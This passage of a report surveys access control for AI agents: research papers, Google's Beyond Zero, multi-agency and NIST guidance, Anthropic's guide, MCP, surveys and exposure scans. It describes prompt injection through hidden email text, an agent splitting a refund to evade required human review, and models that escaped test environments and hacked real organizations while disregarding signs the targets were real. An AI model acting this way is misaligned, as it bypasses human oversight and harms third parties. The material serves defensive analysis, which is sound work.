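Zhou and Zhang (2026) write in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* that an agent works out its actions as it goes, from text that mixes instructions with outside information. To settle the kettle complaint, the assistant might issue a refund, send a replacement, ask for a photograph or look up the courier's delivery record. These actions need different permissions. A refund spends money, while checking a photograph with an outside image service discloses a customer's data to another company. Zhou and Zhang stress that permission for one action doesn't imply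 permission for another. The administrator can grant enough access for every action, though most of it will go unused on a given day, or grant less and accept that the assistant will fail on unusual complaints.

An agent's possible actions can also change after the administrator has listed them. Surapani and colleagues warn that an agent approved to read a calendar may later gain access to email or payments because someone added a tool, without any change to the agent's own code. They cite a count of 177,436 agent tools created in public Model Context Protocol repositories between November 2024 and February 2026.

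An agent can acquire new authority in the middle of a task. In *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) describe an agent that is allowed to spend $20 to rent one isolated, read-only cloud computer. The price, order and payment are all correct, but the computer comes with an administrator's credential and access to outside networks. The purchase still passes every check, because none of the checks covers what the agent can do with the computer.

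How much this matters depends on the agent. The shop's assistant has only a few tools, and someone who knows the business could write sensible rules for it. Writing rules for a general office assistant with email, files and a web browser would be much harder.

### Going too far without an attacker

An AI agent can bypass a control without reading any hostile text. Suppose a shop limits its assistant to $100 per refund so that a human reviews anything larger. A customer honestly reports a broken $120 blender. The payment system refuses a $120 refund, so the assistant issues two refunds of $60. Each refund is within the limit and the customer is happy, but the assistant has bypassed the human review that the shop deliberately required.

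SC Media's *AI agents make identity the front line of enterprise security* (2026) reports that agents can pick up access nobody intended them to have and look for other ways in when something blocks them. The report draws on a conference held by SailPoint, which sells identity products, so it is weak evidence of how common this behavior is. However common it is, Zhou and Zhang point out that finishing a task doesn't show that the agent stayed within its authority. A manager who judged an agent only by the number of complaints it closed could count a case as a success even though the agent had exceeded its authority.

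More ordinary mistakes are possible too. If the payment system is slow to confirm a refund, the assistant may try again and pay twice. If the supervisor withdraws an approval at eleven, a refund the assistant queued at half past ten may still go out. Defenses against prompt injection would not help in any of these cases. A limit on total refunds per order would catch the split refund, and would also catch the double payment if the original refund was for the full price.

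### Are agents just one more kind of non-human identity?

Many identity specialists think agents need no new theory. The fullest statement of this view is *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet. Its authors work for companies including Amazon's cloud business, OpenAI and the identity provider Okta. One of its headings is "Agents are workloads" (a workload is a piece of running software with its own identity), and the draft combines existing standards instead of defining new protocols. A working group has adopted the draft, according to its IETF page.

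IDPro's *Assembly Required* also argues for combining existing standards. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) compares delegating to an agent with letting a calendar application read a user's events, and concludes that the mechanism "needn't be substantially different", although agents' autonomy calls for more care. Booth and colleagues designed their NIST project to show how existing identity standards apply to agents. NIST's *Back to the Future* (August 2026) argues for a strong identity foundation.

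This view is right about credentials. Kasselman and colleagues want every agent to have a unique identifier and credentials that expire, preferably soon, instead of permanent keys. They also insist that the language model never have access to the credentials, so that hostile text can't trick it into revealing them. If someone stole the shop assistant's token anyway, it would stop working once it expired, unlike the Drift tokens, which were so valuable because they gave persistent access.

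The view also holds for logging and network limits. A firewall can stop the assistant from sending the customer list to an unknown address, even if an email has led it to try. A shop that neglected these measures would be vulnerable to attacks much simpler than white text. Human shop assistants already know the rule about refunding the original card, and Surapani and colleagues concede that none of the security principles they apply to agents is new.

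The difficulty begins with judging whether an allowed action serves the task. Kasselman and colleagues recognize that an agent usually receives its "mission" in ordinary language and that something must translate it into permissions. They declare that translation out of scope, which is reasonable for an identity standard. But this leaves out the hardest part of applying least privilege to an agent, which is deciding what the current task needs.

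Suppose the kettle was never cracked. The customer is real, and the hidden text only stops the assistant from asking for the usual photograph. The assistant refunds $40 to the card used for the purchase. The identity is valid, the network address is approved, and the amount and destination are correct. The refund passes every check described so far, including the narrow ones, because the only thing wrong with it is that the customer isn't entitled to it.

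The shop could refuse all refunds until the warehouse has scanned the returned kettle. This replaces a judgment with a fact that another system can confirm, but it also makes the assistant more like the nightly refund program again. A second AI model could review each decision, but if it reads the same email, the same text may mislead it. A human could review a sample of the decisions. The shop doesn't need to stop every bad refund, since dishonest customers fool human clerks too and it can probably absorb some losses of $40. A company whose agent pays new suppliers has no original card to check against and no purchase price to cap the amount, so its security depends much more on whether a person or system can judge which payments the company meant to make.

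## What do current designs and guidance ask for?

In 2026 Google proposed Beyond Zero, a design that uses AI to help judge which actions a company wants its agents to take. Anthropic, NIST and the cyber security agencies of five countries also published advice that year. All of it is voluntary, and nearly all of it assumes that an organization has already done much of the work zero trust requires.

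### Google's plan to check every action

Google's earlier system, BeyondCorp, mainly decided whether a particular person on a given device could use an application. That made sense while users were human and worked at human speed. *Beyond Zero* (Valente and Zalewski, 2026) argues that agents have made both assumptions outdated. Its design makes a separate decision for each action on each resource, so an agent with permission to use Google Drive could still be refused permission to copy a particular file. The decision is the same whether the request comes from a web page, another program or an MCP connection.

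The paper calls fixed rules the "floor". One such rule might stop support staff from opening a VIP customer's data. Above this floor, AI looks for suspicious behavior that no rule covers, such as an employee opening 500% more files than colleagues in similar jobs.

AI models are too slow to study a company's files while somebody waits for a page to load, so Google has them do most of the reading beforehand. They reduce HR records, project plans and documents to short facts that the system can look up quickly. A fact might be that a document is highly confidential, that an agent answers to a certain employee, or that this employee's current assignment involves only customers A, B and C. When a request arrives, the system looks up the relevant facts and applies the rules to them. Slower analysis continues in the background, using server logs, signals from laptops, and agents' prompts, plans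 and tool calls. If it finds something odd, it can raise the user's risk score, which counts against the user's next request, even in a different application.

The system can allow a request, deny it or issue a challenge, which requires more evidence before the request goes through. The user might have to explain why they need a file, touch a security key, get a manager's approval or take a selfie to prove they are at the machine. For more serious suspicions, the system can impose a containment, which removes some or all of a user's access and lasts longer. A user can end some containments by passing a challenge. Others last until the security team has spoken to the user and their manager.

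It's unclear how much of this happens for each request. According to the paper, Google's existing infrastructure is strained by having to authorize "tens of millions" of simultaneous machine-driven actions per second, but the new design mediates "thousands" of decisions per second. The paper doesn't reconcile the two figures. Perhaps most actions pass on a quick lookup and only a small fraction get a closer look. That would be sensible, but it would mean that the AI layer checks only suspicious cases and fixed rules decide nearly everything.

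### SalesGenie

The paper's main example is an internal agent called SalesGenie, which has permission to read sales reports. It acts for an employee who handles financial services customers in the Northeast, and it tries to open a strategic planning document in Google Drive.

1. BeyondCorp's checks come first. The agent and the employee both have valid certificates from an authorized machine, and both may read sales reports. The request passes.
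2. Beyond Zero looks up the employee. Their work covers one region and one industry, and their risk score is up because they have recently tried to open things that have little to do with their job.
3. It looks up the document. Only the Strategy and Finance teams normally use it. It has the highest confidentiality rating, because someone could use it for insider trading.
4. A rule says that anyone who opens data with that rating must have a work assignment that calls for it. This employee has none.
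5. The system issues two challenges. The employee must confirm that they meant the agent to open the document, and must then get approval from the team that owns it.
6. A slower analysis goes through the employee's recent activity. In the example it might find signs that they have been trying to take data out of the company. The employee fails the challenges, and the system contains them.

If hostile text had redirected SalesGenie, an honest employee would say at the first challenge that they had only wanted regional sales figures. A dishonest employee would pass that challenge but probably fail the second. The online shop could likewise ask the supervisor whether they really wanted to send the $900 refund to a bank account the shop had never dealt with.

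The comparison somewhat understates what older controls can do, though. BeyondCorp's check in the example covers sales reports but not the planning document. Ordinary sharing settings that limited the document to Strategy and Finance would have kept SalesGenie out without any AI. Valente and Zalewski consider such access lists too coarse, and people do share files far too widely. But a company that fixed the sharing settings on its most sensitive documents would get some of the same protection with much less effort.

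A fixed rule also triggered the challenges, so no AI had to guess beforehand what SalesGenie intended. AI had helped earlier by working out how sensitive the document was and what the employee's job involved, and it helped afterwards by looking for a pattern. The example therefore makes a stronger case for good labels than for machine judgment of intent.

### Letting an AI judge intent

Elsewhere the paper relies more heavily on such judgment. It proposes comparing what the user wanted with what the agent is trying to do, partly to defend against prompt injection. But hostile text could mislead the model making the comparison as well as the agent. A security team also can't work out in advance what a model will do in a given case, as it can with a fixed rule.

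In Valente and Zalewski's design, fixed rules set the minimum restrictions. The AI can add a challenge or containment, but a mistake by the AI shouldn't open a document that the rules keep closed. They combined fixed rules with AI because a fully dynamic system would be hard to verify. A fixed rule can also check the result of most challenges, such as whether a person touched the security key.

This is a good but partial answer, because the floor depends partly on facts that AI produced. If a model had labeled the planning document as routine, the rule about work assignments would not have applied. An attacker who can edit a document might be able to influence its label. The paper also foresees letting the engine skip some security key touches when it rates the risk as low, and a mistake by the AI would then remove a check instead of adding one.

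False alarms also waste people's time. If a company handled 5 million requests a day and the engine wrongly challenged one in 10,000, its staff would face 500 needless challenges a day, and more as agents made more requests. A wrong containment is worse, because someone can't do their job until it ends. The paper expects the system to make the vast majority of containment decisions by itself, with a tiny percentage going to a human.

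It reports no error rates or other measurements. *Going Beyond Zero* (Adkins and Ramamoorthy, 2026), written for Google in July, says that early prototypes and deployments had improved the detection of access abuse, but it gives no figures either. Adkins and Ramamoorthy promise further papers with data from the rollout. The first BeyondCorp paper was also mostly a plan, and Google published the awkward details two or three years later. The lack of data therefore isn't a bad sign in itself, but it means that nobody outside Google can yet say how well the design works.

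Beyond Zero's biggest difficulty may be getting the data it needs. BeyondCorp required an accurate list of devices, which was hard enough to compile. Beyond Zero also requires an accurate record of what everyone is working on. A laptop's serial number stays the same for years, but a salesperson can take over a sick colleague's customers in a morning. Until someone updates the records, that salesperson looks much like the intruder in another of the paper's examples, who buys a contractor's stolen password and opens documents unrelated to the contractor's work.

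Better data also means closer surveillance of staff. In one scenario, an administrator logs in to a system while looking up basic questions about it that an experienced employee wouldn't need to ask. The system detects this and requires a touch of the security key when the administrator then carries out a rapid series of risky operations. This could well catch an impostor, but it could also flag an administrator who is new or tired, and it works only if the employer records what administrators look up.

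### Advice from six agencies

On May 1, 2026, CISA (2026) announced guidance it had written with the US National Security Agency and the national cyber security centers of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. The guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), is far more cautious than Google's paper. It tells organizations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, and to use them only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". It even suggests that before automating a tedious process, an organization should consider dropping it.

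In the same document, the agencies note that agents are increasingly used in critical infrastructure and defense, and explain how to protect actions such as resetting systems and deleting critical records. An organization that followed the earlier advice would have little need for these protections, so the agencies presumably expect that many won't follow it.

The guidance calls for strict identity controls. Every agent gets its own cryptographic keys, and an administrator enters it in a registry that links it to approved roles. Staff compare the registry with the agents that are running, and systems refuse any agent or key that isn't listed. Credentials expire when the job ends. The agent proves its identity again before each privileged call, and a central policy decision point approves or denies every request.

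One scenario in the guidance shows why approving access once, at the start, isn't enough. A company sets up an agent to sort customer support tickets and look up account details. The company adds a scheduling tool from another supplier without reviewing what the tool can reach, and grants broad access at startup. When an intruder takes over the tool, the agent still relies on permissions the system approved earlier, so the intruder can use the agent to change accounts. Poor segmentation then lets the intruder move on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. NIST's zero trust standard left room for this weakness because it called for access to be granted per session.

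In another scenario, an agent that installs software patches has permission to write almost anywhere on the company's machines. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and it does both. To prevent this, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend controls outside the model. They advise running agents where they can't write to logs and holding any request to delete logs until a human approves it.

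Designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need human approval. Under the guidance, agreement among several agents is enough for moderate-stakes actions, but high-stakes actions should also have human approval. Agreement among agents is a weak safeguard if they all read the same hostile email, so adding human approval gives much more protection.

The document lists more than a hundred recommended practices without ranking them. A small firm would struggle to know where to begin, although the advice to start with low-risk tasks and expand gradually helps. The agencies write that an agent's logs can be huge, repetitive and hard to learn anything from, and that weak testing methods can make it nearly impossible to validate an agent's security. The guidance is voluntary, and the agencies state in a disclaimer that they accept no liability for anyone who relies on it.

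### NIST's work so far

NIST's February 2026 concept paper on agent identity, by Booth and colleagues, contains far more questions than answers. It drew over 600 formal responses, according to the description of *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a November talk by co-author Galluzzo (2026). The description still refers to the resulting project as "planned". Booth and colleagues want the project to produce a practice guide with working examples built from commercial products. NIST published its equivalent guide for zero trust in 2025, five years after the zero trust standard.

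The project's first phase covers agents that an organization runs itself and excludes external agents from untrusted sources. It would cover the online shop's refund assistant but not a shopping agent that a customer sends to negotiate with it, though the shop may soon have to deal with both.

In August NIST described early deployments of agents, and many of the practices it saw were familiar. People share their own passwords with agents. Developers give agents permanent keys and leave the keys unprotected in configuration files and logs. Employees run agents on their own laptops under their own accounts, so the agent can do everything the employee can and nobody can tell their actions apart. NIST attributes this to pressure to show results quickly.

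The August post also cautions against relying on human approval. It compares agents that constantly ask for permission to a known attack on MFA, in which a thief who has a password sends the victim repeated login prompts until the victim taps "approve" to make them stop. An agent can accidentally train its user to approve requests for the same reason. NIST points to "flight plans", in which a user approves a course of action in advance, as one possible remedy. A flight plan for the shop's assistant would still need limits on amounts and recipients, or the user would just be giving the same careless approval earlier in the day.

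NIST's most concrete advice concerns tokens. Ordinary access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them. The August post recommends standards that tie a token to a secret key, so that a program must prove it has the key whenever it uses the token. If the tokens stolen from Drift, the sales chatbot, had been of this kind, the thieves would have needed the keys as well. On September 15 NIST (2026) finalized guidelines on protecting tokens. According to *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026), they explain how federal agencies and cloud providers should issue, check and revoke tokens securely. The guidelines apply to every kind of token, so they help with agents too, though they aren't specifically about agents.

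For finer control, NIST mostly points to standards that other bodies are developing. Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension, lets a token specify an exact amount and recipient. Transaction Tokens would carry the details of an authorization along a chain of agents, so that each handover could narrow it. AuthZEN gives programs a common way to query an external policy decision point. Together these standards provide much of the infrastructure for authorizing individual actions, but a company still has to decide which actions to allow.

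In October, Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026) continued the series that began with the August post. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), published the same month, covers what to do after controls fail. It sets out ten voluntary practices for organizations that train or test highly capable agents, and says the practices may also suit organizations that deploy such agents. It defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an attacker directed, and that break the limits or security controls the operator set. An agent that split a large payment to avoid human review could qualify. The hidden note in the kettle email wouldn't, because it came from an attacker. After an incident, the practices call for verifying and strengthening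 containment before the agent resumes work.

In ten months, NIST has finished general guidance on tokens, voluntary practices for incidents, and some explanatory posts. It doesn't seem to have settled its February question about how to give an unpredictable agent least privilege.

### Anthropic's guide

Anthropic's *Zero Trust for AI agents* (2026) introduced a guide for companies on May 27. The guide sets out an eight-phase process that covers identity, access, sandboxes (closed environments that limit what a program can touch), checks on the agent's inputs and outputs, and protection for its memory. Anthropic sells agents, so it has an interest in persuading companies that they can deploy them safely. But it also warns of the central problem, which is that traditional access controls won't stop agents from misusing legitimate permissions.

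The guide's most useful idea is to ask whether a control makes an attack impossible or merely tedious. If the shop limited its assistant to one refund a minute, a thief's software could wait. But if the payment system only pays refunds to the original card, the thief can't send the money to a stranger's account, however long the software waits. *Zero Trust, Zero Citations* objects that attackers have to pay for the AI they use, so a tedious attack still costs them money. That's true, but the cost matters most when each theft is worth little, and it is much less reassuring for a company whose agent can make large payments.

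Hardt (2026), in *Anthropic's Zero Trust for AI Agents Sets the Right Test*, praises the framework and argues that bearer tokens fail its test. An early expiry date gives a thief less time, but until the token expires, the thief needs only the token to use it.

The guide sorts its controls into three tiers to suit organizations with different levels of maturity and risk tolerance. Identity Defined Security Alliance's *Enforcing Anthropic’s Zero Trust for AI Agents Framework* lists them as Foundation, Enterprise and Advanced, but Anthropic's own announcement calls them Foundation, Advanced and Optimized. Because "Advanced" is the top tier in one version and the middle tier in the other, a supplier that claims to be at that level should say which version it means. Pomerium's *Understanding Anthropic's Zero Trust for AI Agents Guide* quotes the guide's prediction that today's Advanced controls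 will become the Enterprise standard and today's Enterprise controls will become the Foundation. If that happens, a company that keeps the same controls could drop a tier.

*Zero Trust, Zero Citations* points out that the guide has no named authors or references. It rates the security advice as competent but finds errors in the rest. For example, the guide says the US government requires all federal agencies to adopt zero trust by 2027, but that is the Pentagon's deadline, and civilian agencies had an earlier one. The wrong date does little harm by itself, but without sources, readers can't tell which of the recommended controls are backed by evidence. Many of the recommendations also come with a tip about Anthropic's own coding agent.

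A more serious objection, from *Anthropic's Zero Trust Agents*, is that the guide doesn't explain how to decide whether an action belongs to the agent's task. The article proposes short-lived grants for single operations, such as permission to run the tests in one code repository for the next five minutes. Only a separate program can carry out the operation, and it needs a valid grant to do so. If the agent passes part of the work to another agent, the second agent gets its own, narrower grant.

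This design would put the check in the right place, since hostile text might persuade an agent to request a bad grant but couldn't let it act without one. Someone still has to write the policy that decides which grants to issue. For a routine process such as checking invoices, the article's proposal is to base them on a written definition of the steps. For an open-ended assistant, it is to use a profile of the user's maximum authority and require approval for riskier actions. That is a much looser limit, and open-ended assistants were already the hardest case.

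Some of what the guide covers is not new. According to the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, Anthropic names five kinds of threat with no clean equivalent in traditional zero trust. Prompt injection fits that description, but another of the five, abuse of identities and privileges, is how most of the large breaches since 2023 happened.

### Authorization in MCP

Unlike the other documents, the Model Context Protocol is something agents run on, so a rule in it can reach many products at once. Booth and colleagues note that its authorization rules follow the draft of OAuth 2.1. When a server requires authorization, the user typically logs in and approves the connection. The agent's software then receives a token to present with its requests.

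Such a token normally doesn't establish whether a new figure for a worker's hours is correct, so the payroll server's developer is responsible for checking that. The developer can also leave out authorization altogether.

MCP also has a feature called elicitation, which lets a server ask the user for more information in the middle of a task, such as when an instruction is ambiguous. A server could also use it to ask for a password, and NIST notes that the protocol includes a specific warning against requesting sensitive information this way. A malicious developer can ignore that warning, so the software that displays the request has to help the user recognize a malicious one.

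### How they compare

| | Beyond Zero | Six-agency guidance | NIST's agent work | Anthropic's guide | MCP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent identity** | Separate from the user's, and linked to it | Own keys, listed in a registry | Own identifier, tied to whoever operates it | Own cryptographic identity | OAuth, if the server requires it |
| **Short-lived credentials** | Not a focus | Expire when the job ends | Recommended | Recommended | Expiry not required as of May 2026 |
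| **Per-action authorization** | Central to the design | Central decision on each request | Open question, with standards in development | Limits per task, and checks on the values in tool calls | Request names the tool, and the server judges the rest |
| **Isolation** | Cuts off access after signs of trouble | Separate zones for risky agents | Sandboxes for agents on laptops | Sandboxes | Outside the authorization rules |
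| **Human approval** | When risk looks high | Before high-impact actions | Useful, but easy to overuse | Available for chosen actions | Recommended |
| **Logging** | Feeds later decisions | Thorough, and out of the agent's reach | Should link each action to agent and user | Tamper-proof records | Outside the authorization rules |
| **Binding?** | No | No | No | No | Only for software that follows the protocol, and authorization is optional |

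Current designs and guidance agree most about identity. None of them recommends letting an agent use an employee's login, although NIST reports that this is common. They disagree more about human approval. The six agencies want it before any high-impact action, NIST is concerned about people who approve everything, and Google hopes to ask for approval only when something looks wrong. These positions are compatible if high-impact actions are rare. In a finance department where every payment is high-impact, a company would have to choose between slow payments and careless approvals.

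None of these documents has the force of the orders that pushed federal agencies to plan for zero trust. MCP comes closest, because other products may be unable to connect to one that breaks the protocol. A future version that required authorization could therefore have more effect than further recommendations, but only on agents that connect through MCP.

### What they all take for granted

Each of these designs needs a list of the agents it is supposed to control. The six agencies explicitly ask for one. Google's system has to identify which human controls each agent, and NIST's post notes that agents on employees' laptops make a central list hard to keep. Federal agencies have had trouble listing even their sensors and laboratory equipment, which stay where they are installed. Agents are likely to be harder to list, because an employee can start one in a few minutes and delete it the same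 afternoon.

The registry also misses agents that use an employee's password. Systems can refuse an agent whose key isn't on the list, but these agents present no key of their own, so the system takes them for the employee and lets them in. The rule therefore stops agents that somebody set up properly and forgot to register, but not the ones that NIST describes. To stop those, a company has to make borrowed logins harder to use, for instance with phishing-resistant MFA that requires a physical touch. Even that won't help if the agent runs on a laptop where the employee has already logged in.

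The other large assumption is that software accepts fine-grained rules. A policy engine may allow an agent to change only the hours on one worker's record, but an old payroll system may only distinguish between users who can edit records and users who can't. A gateway in front of the payroll system could inspect each request if someone programs it to read the system's format. When another company runs the software, the customer may not be able to add a gateway. Valente and Zalewski ask the industry to make outside policy decisions a standard feature of every cloud service, and to label each request with the agent, the user and the task behind it. Google needs other companies to change their products before its design can work everywhere, and a hospital or a city government depends on such changes even more.

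Finally, the guidance builds on zero trust that is already in place. The six agencies end with a list of steps to take before introducing agents, including strong authentication, least privilege and replacing permanent passwords and keys with temporary ones. NIST advises organizations to take a "clear-eyed" look at their existing identity systems first, because agents will make any gaps worse. Google describes Beyond Zero as an extension of BeyondCorp, which took the company most of a decade. An organization that has finished this groundwork can add agents to it, but most large organizations haven't finished and would have to do the groundwork and secure agents at the same time.

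## Are organizations enforcing boundaries around agents now?

Most organizations are not enforcing boundaries around agents, judging by what they report. In four surveys from 2026, fewer than a quarter of respondents said their organizations kept a live inventory of AI agents, applied access rules to them very consistently, or automatically blocked actions outside an agent's scope. Scans of the internet have found thousands of MCP servers that require no login. AI companies' own agents got into other organizations' systems during tests, even though these companies understand the risk better than most.

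### What security staff report

In May 2026 the research firm Market Connections surveyed 275 IT and security leaders in US civilian and defense agencies. GovExec's *From Policy to Practice* reports that 11% had fully integrated AI into their zero trust architecture and only 24% had "real visibility" into what AI systems do through APIs, the interfaces that let one program use another. Kovalsky's *The First Federal Guidance on AI Agents Is Here* describes the 24% as having "high or complete visibility" and adds that 78% thought agents should be managed under zero trust like anything else. Kovalsky works for Netskope, the security company that sponsored the survey.

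The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, ran the other three surveys, each with a sponsor that sells identity or security products for agents. It announced the first in February (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026), and the sponsor, Strata, gives the main results on its page *CSA SURVEY REPORT 2026* (2026). Aembit sponsored the second, which Baron (2026) reports in *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI*. It had 228 respondents, according to Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?*. Token Security paid for the third and helped write its questions, as the Alliance disclosed in April (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026).

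| Control | Share reporting it | Sponsor | Respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI fully integrated into zero trust | 11% | Netskope | 275 |
| Policy enforced consistently across agents, apps, endpoints, cloud and online software | 13% | Netskope | 275 |
| Access rules applied "very consistently" to agents | 22% | Aembit | 228 |
| Real-time inventory of agents | 21% | Strata | 285 |
| Out-of-scope actions blocked automatically | 11% | Token Security | 418 |
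| Formal process for retiring agents | 21% | Token Security | 418 |

The numbers are low partly because the questions are strict. An agency that enforces its policy everywhere except in one online service would not count toward the 13%. In the Aembit survey, another 32% applied their access rules "mostly" consistently, which brings the total to 54%. Only 11% of Token Security's respondents block an out-of-scope action automatically, but 38% require a human to approve it. Requiring approval is also enforcement, provided the human reads the request. Another 24% only log the action and let it go ahead.

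Some respondents also had little to control. Baron reports that 18% used no AI agents at all.

None of the surveys measures what share of an organization's agents have enforced boundaries. Aembit's respondents could choose several answers about the identities their agents use, and 43% chose shared accounts, 36% a dedicated identity for the agent and 31% a human user's identity. A company with one agent on an employee's login and 500 on their own identities would give the same answers as a company with those numbers reversed. Still, nearly a third of these organizations run at least one agent on an employee's login, which all the major guidance advises against.

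Kovalsky writes of "11 percent of agencies", but the federal percentages are shares of the people Market Connections counted, several of whom may work for the same agency.

All four sponsors benefit from alarming results, but security staff may overrate their own work. In the Token Security survey, 68% were highly confident that they could see their agents, yet 82% had discovered an unknown agent in the past year. If everyone answered both questions, at least half of the respondents were in both groups.

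Confidence and the discovery of unknown agents may be compatible, although the Cloud Security Alliance presents them as a contradiction. A team that searches its network every week will find unknown agents and have good reason for confidence. The other 18% aren't necessarily safer, since a team that never looks will find nothing. In its press release headline, the Alliance also says that 82% of enterprises "have" unknown agents, but the respondents reported finding them, after which the agents were no longer unknown.

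Respondents' admissions that they don't know something are probably more reliable than their confidence ratings, since nobody gains much by pretending not to know. A third of Aembit's respondents couldn't say how often their agents' credentials change. When asked who mainly owns agents' access, 28% named the security team, 21% the developers, 19% the IT department and 9% the identity team, and 9% said there was no clear owner.

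### What outsiders can measure

MCP servers on the public internet are one of the few parts of agent security that researchers can check without asking the owner. In *MCP Servers on the Internet*, the scanning company Censys counted 12,520 reachable services on April 28, 2026, and more than 21,000 on May 6. Censys had started collecting this data only four days before the first count, so much of the increase probably came from finding servers that already existed. At least one of the services looked like a decoy set up to attract attackers.

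*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) confirmed 7,973 live servers and found that 3,233 of them, about 41%, required no authentication. Anybody who could reach one of these could use its tools. Most of the unauthenticated servers in a random sample were tests or demonstrations without sensitive data, but one was a company's customer database, intended for internal use, that gave any visitor access to more than 5,000 records with names, phone numbers and addresses. The 41% is therefore a good measure of how often authentication is missing, but not of how much private data is exposed.

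A server can require a login and still implement it insecurely. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one flaw in each. But they couldn't test 316 others because of strict company controls, so the sample probably excludes many of the best-protected servers.

In *The risk hiding behind exposed MCP servers*, the security company Wiz reports from its own cloud data that MCP is present in 80% of cloud environments. About one in six of those, or roughly 13% of all the environments, exposes at least one MCP server to the internet. About 42% of the exposed servers returned real data to an anonymous caller, but only about 10% exposed a sensitive system. The difference is unsurprising because some services, such as weather forecasts, are meant for everyone.

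Wiz found that nearly all of these servers used MCP's original version, which had no authentication, while Censys found 89% using the March 2025 version. MCP servers generally answer in whatever version the caller requests if they support it, so both results may partly reflect how each company set up its scanner. This makes it hard to tell how many owners run old software and how many run newer software without turning on authentication.

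Even an accurate list wouldn't stay accurate for long. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) confirmed 464 public MCP servers in a July 2026 scan, and 41.6% of them, or about 193, had disappeared when it scanned again about three days later. Some may only have been offline, and companies' internal servers presumably last longer than hobbyists' projects. But a security team that updates its inventory every quarter, as it might for laptops, would miss many short-lived servers.

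These scans can't find an agent that runs on an employee's laptop with the employee's password. Nearly all the evidence on borrowed logins and unregistered agents comes from the surveys.

### The pace of deployment

Agents are arriving much faster than zero trust did. According to TechInformed, Gartner predicted that up to 40% of business applications would include task-specific agents by the end of 2026, up from less than 5% in 2025.

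Pentagon workers have built 100,000 AI "agents" for unclassified networks, according to a headline listed beside PubKGroup's *Less than Half of Federal Agencies Have Met Identity Management Rules*. The headline puts "agents" in quotation marks, and many may be little more than chatbots with saved instructions. Still, the total averages about 1,700 for each of the department's 58 components. One of those components, the Defense Media Activity, couldn't list all its IT assets in 2025.

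Securing the agents one at a time would take far too long. In the Aembit survey, the Cloud Security Alliance asked how much engineering time it takes to set up and maintain a typical agent's login and credentials, and 23% of respondents said one to three days, while 20% said four to ten. At one day each, 100,000 agents would take 400 people a year. The department could avoid most of this work if the agents all run on a shared platform that limits what each can reach, but whether they do isn't public. An error in such a platform's settings would also affect every agent on it.

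### Tests that were open to the internet

AI companies should be the most likely to enforce boundaries around agents. They know what their agents can do, employ specialists in controlling them, and have a strong interest in avoiding embarrassment. If they leave gaps, lack of knowledge can't be the main reason other organizations do.

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then searched its own records and eventually found four incidents in which Claude models had entered real organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

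Anthropic has published the most about its own cases. In each test, the model had to find information hidden on a fictional organization's machines. Anthropic wanted to measure the models' full abilities, so it ran them without the safeguards against hacking that come with its products. This was supposed to be safe because the tests had no connection to the internet.

The models had internet access, although their written instructions said they didn't. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding with Irregular, the firm whose test environments Anthropic was using. A misconfiguration had left the connection open, and neither company knew. Careful checks before the tests, or live monitoring during them, could have revealed it. The instructions also didn't limit where the models could search.

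This was perimeter security used to contain the models. Anthropic relied on one boundary around the whole test and had no checks on individual actions inside it, because everything inside was supposed to be fictional. When the boundary was missing, nothing else prevented the models from reaching other people's computers.

### Who noticed

The testers did not notice the incidents at the time and, as far as Anthropic could establish, neither did the victims. The earliest of the first three incidents took place in April. Anthropic began its search on July 23, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and identified all three the next day. When it contacted the affected organizations on July 27, it could reach only two at first, and neither had detected the activity.

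One automatic control did work in a test where a model published a harmful package to a public software repository. The repository's own security system removed the package after about an hour, but 15 outside systems had already downloaded and run it.

Anthropic also had trouble working out which tests to examine. Its first review covered 141,006 test runs in which a model might have been able to reach the internet, but missed some that had reached it. In August, while collecting records for an outside investigation, staff found those runs and a fourth incident, which had gone unnoticed since January. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million records. An automated first pass flagged 9.2 million of them, and a Claude model reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious, according to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity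 incidents*, which Anthropic published in September.

Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July, it thought that they were closer to operational failures than to model failures, and that the models seemed to have attacked real targets because they mistook them for part of the exercise. By September, Anthropic had concluded that the models had tended to disregard evidence that the internet was real and had been reckless in pursuing their task. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said they were.

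Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company, assumed that the company was part of the exercise, and continued. When researchers reran parts of that test with clues that nobody had authorized the attack, it went ahead much less often. Claude Mythos 5 stopped only when it had unambiguous evidence that it was on the real internet. Clear instructions therefore help, but they can't replace a policy enforcement point, because the model can read an instruction and act against it.

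Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos responded to both companies' disclosures within days in *When AI doesn't know the target is real*. He treats the incidents as failures of containment, in which security basics that are three decades old still decide the outcome. This fits Anthropic's four cases well, and Anthropic agrees that they wouldn't have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended. It fits OpenAI's disclosure less well. OpenAI's models got through an existing boundary by exploiting a previously unknown flaw, so confirming beforehand that the connection was closed would not have been enough.

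### What changed at Anthropic

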